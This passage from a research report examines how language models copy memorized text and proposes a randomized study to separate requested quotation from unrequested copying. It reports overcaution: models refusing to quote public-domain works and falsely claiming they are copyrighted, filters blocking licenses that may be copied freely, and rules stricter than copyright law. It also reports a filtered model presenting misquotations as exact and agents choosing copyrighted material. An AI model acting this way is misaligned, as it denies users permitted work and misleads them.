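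The method does not adjust when a user asks for a quotation. A requested poem will be intact only if the safe model also gives its words a high probability. It may do so for Wordsworth, since its training data includes public-domain text, but it is so small that it will have memorized far fewer poems than Llama 3.1 70B. A critic who wants one sentence from a recent novel would probably get an inaccurate quotation. The main experiments measured copying and quality, but not whether the method allows quotation on request.

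### Refusals and invented quotations

Some models have refused to quote text that anyone may copy. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD*, tested chatbots on 100 famous poems and 100 books in the public domain, either by requesting the text or by supplying its first 50 words. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of the poem prompts and 75% of the book prompts, while GPT-4o refused at most 2% of each. Claude 3 Haiku declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, saying it was under copyright.

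GPT-4o also refused 98% of direct requests for copyrighted best-sellers, so it could tell the two groups apart fairly well. Refusal training had taught it to recognize a request for a book, but it refused none of the prompts that contained only the first 50 words of one of those best-sellers. On those prompts, its longest match with the book averaged about nine words, up from two.

OpenAI's memorandum explains why the distinction is hard for models to learn. Initial training does not distinguish a sequence that is common because it is an idiom or a public-domain speech from one that is common because many people quote a popular novel. Developers have to teach the difference afterwards.

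More recent complaints from users show that filters wrongly block some text, but not how often. In September 2025 mccoyb, in *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, described asking Claude Code for a standard software license and getting a filter error. In May 2026 freedomben, in *Claude claims the AGPLv3 license violates it's content policy*, reported the same problem with a related license on three projects. Programmers need these licenses word for word, and anyone is allowed to copy them. Copilot once started an empty file with an unrequested license, so a filter that blocks licenses might stop the model from inserting them unasked but also block them when a user asks.

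Google's Gemini has stopped partway through answers based on text that users had supplied. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas was trying to translate material from their own website. Someone replied on Google's forum that there was no way around the filter. Another post, *finishReason*, describes the same error when a legal assistant summarized contracts and leases that its users had uploaded. Excluding the prompt's text before looking for matches, as Aerni and colleagues did, should prevent many of these errors.

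A wrong quotation can be worse than a refusal, because the reader may not notice it. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 for the first 100 words of the first *Harry Potter* novel, it gave them correctly. With the MemFree filter switched on, it still presented its answer as the first 100 words, but wrote that the Dursleys were proud that "there were no strange people in their neighborhood". ParaPO could also cause a model to misquote, and ParaPO's recall score might not reveal this, since a recitation can pass with nearly half of the words wrong.

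Other researchers have tried to make models quote more. In 2023 Orion Weller and colleagues added phrases such as "According to Wikipedia" to prompts and found that the answers shared more text with Wikipedia. Prompts that discouraged such overlap reduced it. Quote-Tuning, which Jingyu Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is roughly the reverse of ParaPO. It trains a model to prefer answers that contain more text from a trusted collection. In both cases, overlap with any part of the collection raises the score, so a higher score doesn't show that the user got the right passage. Quote-Tuning could also make unrequested copying more common unless the training ties quotation to a request.

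Looking up a requested quotation is safer than having the model recite it from memory. A chatbot could fetch Wordsworth's poem from a library and insert it, and its developer could then suppress memorized text much more aggressively. When mccoyb pasted the whole license into the prompt, Claude Code could create the file. Ideally, ordinary software would insert the text, because models also make mistakes when they copy from a prompt. When told to repeat 50-token passages, OLMo 2 32B reproduced only about 70% of them exactly. The system would still have to recognize that the user wanted a quotation, which is easiest when the request is explicit.

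### What developers' rules say about quoting

Developers also give their models written rules. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the instructions that model received in the company's apps as of September 1, 2026. They forbid Claude to give out lyrics, poetry or extracts from books and articles, even a line or two. Lyrics and poems from before 1929 are allowed, but Claude must date a work from its own knowledge, not the user's claims, and decline if it is unsure. After one refusal, it must also decline narrower versions of the request for the rest of the conversation.

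Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared these instructions with the previous version and found that the section was new. It appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over lyrics, and Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence.

Read literally, the rule is stricter than copyright law. It has no exception for a critic who needs to quote one line of a new poem. Its exception for old works mentions lyrics and poems but not books, so it would still forbid quoting the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. U.S. copyright has also expired for works published in 1929 and 1930. Claude may not apply the rule this literally, but measuring that would require a test like the one in *SHIELD*.

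The rule settles one ambiguous kind of image request. If a description clearly identifies a known character, Claude must treat it as if the user had named the character. In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. This prevents a copy whether or not the parent meant Sonic.

OpenAI's published rules are more general. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the 2024 version of the spec, which tells the model to respect creators' rights "while striving to be helpful to users". The rule's examples are requests for a song's lyrics and for the text of a paywalled article. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the same rule among the February 2025 version's platform rules, which OpenAI sets itself.

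In all of these examples, the user wants an existing work or describes one, so a model can follow such a rule by examining the request. To follow it while writing a new story, the model would also have to detect when its next sentence is memorized.

Models don't always respect a source's copyright, even when they can see the source. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) gave AI agents commercial tasks, such as building a website or designing merchandise, and a choice between public-domain and copyrighted material. The agents sometimes chose the copyrighted works.

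## How would a study that separates the two be designed?

Chen and colleagues measured both copying in new writing and recitation on request in the same models, but they had no comparison group of texts from outside the models' training data. Barmina and colleagues could search all of their models' training data, but most of their prompts asked for nothing in particular. No published study appears to combine both strengths. The design proposed below uses existing methods, but nobody has run it yet.

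### Three instructions and two groups of texts

The study needs several thousand short, little-known texts, some of which are in the model's training data. Forgotten Victorian poems would do. As in the psychologists' three-stage experiment, the researchers give different requests about the same material. For a poem about a lighthouse at low tide, the three instructions could be:

1. Recite the poem, which the prompt identifies by title and author.
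2. Write a new poem about a lighthouse at low tide.
3. Explain why lighthouses flash at different speeds.

Crossing the instructions with the two groups of texts gives six combinations.

| Instruction | Text in the training data | Text not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recite it | Requested reproduction | Lucky guesses |
| Write something new | Unrequested reproduction and coincidence | Coincidence |
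| Neutral task | Copying set off by the subject alone, and coincidence | Coincidence |

The first row is needed because a model that can't recite any of the poems probably hasn't stored them well. If it also doesn't copy them into new poems, we learn little about how it behaves with texts it has stored. The neutral task tests whether the subject alone is enough to make the model copy the old text, or whether it copies only when it has to write a poem.

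Every prompt should start a new conversation, so that a recited poem can't influence the next answer. Web search should be off. Someone who knows only the subject of each poem should write the second and third instructions, because a detailed description can supply the poem's wording.

Some wording may still leak into the prompts, but the unseen texts serve as a negative control if the researchers treat them exactly as they treat the training texts. As Cooper and colleagues point out, hints in the prompt then raise the match rate for both groups, so subtracting the rate for unseen texts from the rate for training texts removes the hints' effect.

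### Randomizing what the model reads

The subtraction works only if the two groups of texts are otherwise alike. Researchers often use texts from after a model's training ended as the unseen group. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the groups then also differ in date, as the Wikipedia passages did in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

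Randomization avoids this problem. Before training, the researchers randomly assign each text to be included or left out, so the groups differ only by chance in age, style and fame.

The closest existing resource is a family of open models that Wei, Godbole and colleagues describe in *Hubble* (2025). The eight main models come in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with extra material inserted, including passages from old books. The pairs cover two model sizes (one billion and eight billion weights) and two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens).

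Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each inserted passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The passages with zero copies are the unseen group. To keep the counts accurate, they also searched the ordinary web text for the longer inserted items and removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with them.

Their main finding is that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole collection. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion when the number of copies was the same. When the researchers inserted the passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them.

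The zero-copy passages are a better control than the other model in the pair. Wei and colleagues also inserted invented biographies that all followed one template. Even the zero-copy biographies were more predictable to the models trained with these insertions than to their paired models, because the trained models had learned the template from the other biographies. If the study had only compared the two models, this effect would have looked like memory of particular biographies.

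The training data has to contain enough copies of each passage for the model to produce matches that can be counted. For passages from little-known books, a test based on the largest model's token probabilities barely distinguished passages inserted once from passages never inserted (an AUC of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5). The AUC rose to 0.73 at 16 copies and to nearly 1 at 64. Token probabilities also reveal memorized text that users would never see. In a matched comparison, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A study of what users receive therefore has to count matches in the model's actual answers.

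No one has yet given the Hubble models the three instructions. Wei and colleagues tested the book passages by measuring the probabilities the models assigned to them and by prompting the models with 50-token openings. These are base models, so someone would first have to train them to follow instructions, using material that contains none of the inserted passages. The resulting copying rates would not carry over directly to commercial chatbots, which are trained on far more text. Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

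### Comparing many models with and without a text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, take randomization further and calculate a score for every single document. For a document x, the score is:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Performance here is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300.

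A news story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 28 percentage points. An automated report about stock options scored only 0.04, because models that weren't trained on it had been trained on many similar reports. A test that only measured whether a model could predict the text might have classified both documents as memorized.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues needed hundreds of models because two models trained on the same data differ somewhat by chance. With a single pair, that difference would hide the effect of one document. The rankings of documents became fairly stable at around 96 models. The models in the experiment had only about 112 million weights, and training that many models the size of a current chatbot would be too expensive. The Hubble method needs far fewer models because it averages over many passages, but it can't give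 a reliable result for a single passage.

Documents with many near-duplicates get low scores, since the models trained without one copy have usually been trained on another. The Lord's Prayer would presumably score close to zero, even if every model could reproduce it. Withholding all copies of a text together makes more sense for a study of what users receive.

The definition works with any measure of performance. If we replace prediction accuracy with the share of answers to "write something new" that contain x, the score becomes the rate of unrequested reproduction caused by training on x.

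### A worked example

Suppose that researchers collect 10,000 answers to "write something new" prompts for each group of texts. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Answers | Matches | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen texts | 10,000 | 60 | 0.60% |
| Unseen texts | 10,000 | 12 | 0.12% |
| Difference | | | 0.48% |

The excess due to memorization is 0.48%, or about one answer in 208. A study without the second group would have reported 0.60%.

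This is stronger evidence than the 60 matches alone. Any one match could have come from predictable wording, hints in the prompt or another document that quotes the poem. But because a lottery decided which poems the model was trained on, these explanations apply equally to both groups, apart from chance.

If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 0.17 percentage points, which puts the excess between 0.31% and 0.65%. But the answers may not be independent, because some prompts lead to copying repeatedly. If the matches came in bunches of about ten, the margin would be roughly three times as wide, and the range would include zero. To account for this, Barmina and colleagues calculated their margins by resampling whole prompts, each with all ten of its answers.

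### Sorting real requests

In the experiment, the researchers know what each prompt requests because they wrote it. To measure how often ordinary users receive unrequested copies, they also need real conversations, where someone has to judge whether the user requested the copied text. Requested matches are so much more common than unrequested ones that a few misjudgments can distort the result.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of a million prompts ask for a quotation, and that 30% of those produce a match, compared with 0.01% of the rest. Suppose also that the raters mistake 2% of the requests for non-requests.

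| Prompts | Number | Matches | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Real non-requests | 990,000 | 99 | 0.010% |
| Labelled as non-requests | 990,200 | 159 | 0.016% |

Raters put only 200 requests in the wrong group, but those requests produce 60 matches, which raises the apparent rate of unrequested copying by about 60%. The true inflation might be smaller, because raters will mostly mislabel vague requests, which may produce fewer matches. If they matched half as often, the inflation would be about 30%.

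The opposite mistake, labelling non-requests as requests, barely changes this rate. If raters mislabelled 2% of the non-requests this way, the rate among the remaining non-requests would stay at about 0.01%, but the apparent match rate for requests would fall from 30% to about 10%.

### Reducing and correcting the errors

Two raters should label each prompt independently, without seeing the model's answer. A rater who sees Wordsworth in the answer is more likely to read an ambiguous prompt as a request for Wordsworth. The raters should see the earlier turns of the conversation and be able to answer "unclear". The study can then report the rate of unrequested reproduction twice, counting the unclear prompts first as requests and then as non-requests.

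The raters' agreement needs careful reporting because requests are rare. Two raters who each picked 1% of the prompts at random would agree 98% of the time. A statistic called kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each label 100 of 10,000 prompts as requests, and 80 of those prompts are the same. They agree on 99.6% of all prompts, but kappa is only (0.996 − 0.9802) ÷ 0.0198, or about 0.80.

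Researchers can also correct the count if they know how often the raters make mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends such a correction for studies in which a language model grades answers, since a grader's errors bias the raw score. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's work in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate the error rates from a set of answers with known labels. Applied to requests, it is:

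true share of requests = (labelled share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real requests that the raters recognize, and specificity is the share of non-requests that they recognize. In the example, the raters label 2,940 of the 3,099 matches as requested, or 94.9%. With a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 100%, the corrected share is 96.8%, or 3,000 matches. That leaves 99 unrequested matches, which is the true number in the example.

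But here a small error in the estimated sensitivity greatly changes the corrected count. If the researchers took the sensitivity to be 97%, they would calculate 68 unrequested matches, and at 99% they would calculate 129. Even measuring the sensitivity to within one percentage point takes about 750 requests with known labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can also add serious bias when the judge is poor, or when the error rates come from data unlike the data under study. Error rates from one chatbot's users might not apply to another's.

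Rechecking the matches themselves is safer. In the example, a second team could read all 159 prompts behind the apparently unrequested matches in a day or two. Mixing in a similar number of prompts that led to no match would keep the team from knowing which prompts had produced matches. The total number of non-requests does not have to be checked as carefully, because the 200 mislabelled prompts barely change it.

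### What a report should state

Readers can't interpret a copying rate without knowing how the researchers produced it. At a minimum, a report should state:

- where the prompts came from, who sorted the requests and how often the raters agreed;
- the match rule, including the minimum length, the differences it tolerates and how it treats text from the prompt;
- the control rate, meaning how often the same procedure found matches with unseen texts;
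- the denominator, such as all conversations or only requests for new writing;
- the uncertainty, calculated in a way that allows for repeated copying from the same prompt;
- whether retrieval was on, and whether a filter could have removed copied text.

It also helps to publish the lengths of all the matches, which Cooper found missing from the first version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

The size of the control group limits how small a rate the study can detect. Cooper and colleagues show that a study with N unseen texts as controls can't certify a false-positive rate below 1 ÷ (N + 1). With 10,000 texts, the limit is about 0.01%, as large as the entire unrequested rate in the second example.

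### What outsiders can't do

Anyone with access to a chatbot can try the three instructions, but only its developer can randomly choose which texts it is trained on. Outsiders who don't know the training data also can't be sure that a text is missing from it. They can use recent texts as the unseen group, as Aerni and colleagues did with news events, and accept that the groups differ in other ways. Sometimes no close match exists. Cooper and colleagues note, for example, that there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones.

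Jie Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher put a random nine-digit number in each article before publishing it, and later check how highly a model ranks that number among the billion possibilities. A model that had never trained on the article would rank that number in its top 1,000 at most one time in a million. The check requires access to the model's probabilities. It can show that a developer trained the model on the article, but not that the model reproduces the article's sentences for users who didn't ask for them.

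Outsiders also can't calculate the rate in real use without the developer's logs. Public collections such as WildChat contain real requests, but they may not represent a product's ordinary users. Outsiders may not know about hidden instructions or filters.

A developer could do most of this without training any extra models. Before its next training run, it could toss a coin for each of several thousand licensed poems to decide whether to include it, and leave all copies of the excluded poems out of the training data. After release, it could search its logs for poems from both groups and have raters sort the matches by whether the prompt requested the poem. It could then publish the counts without the conversations.
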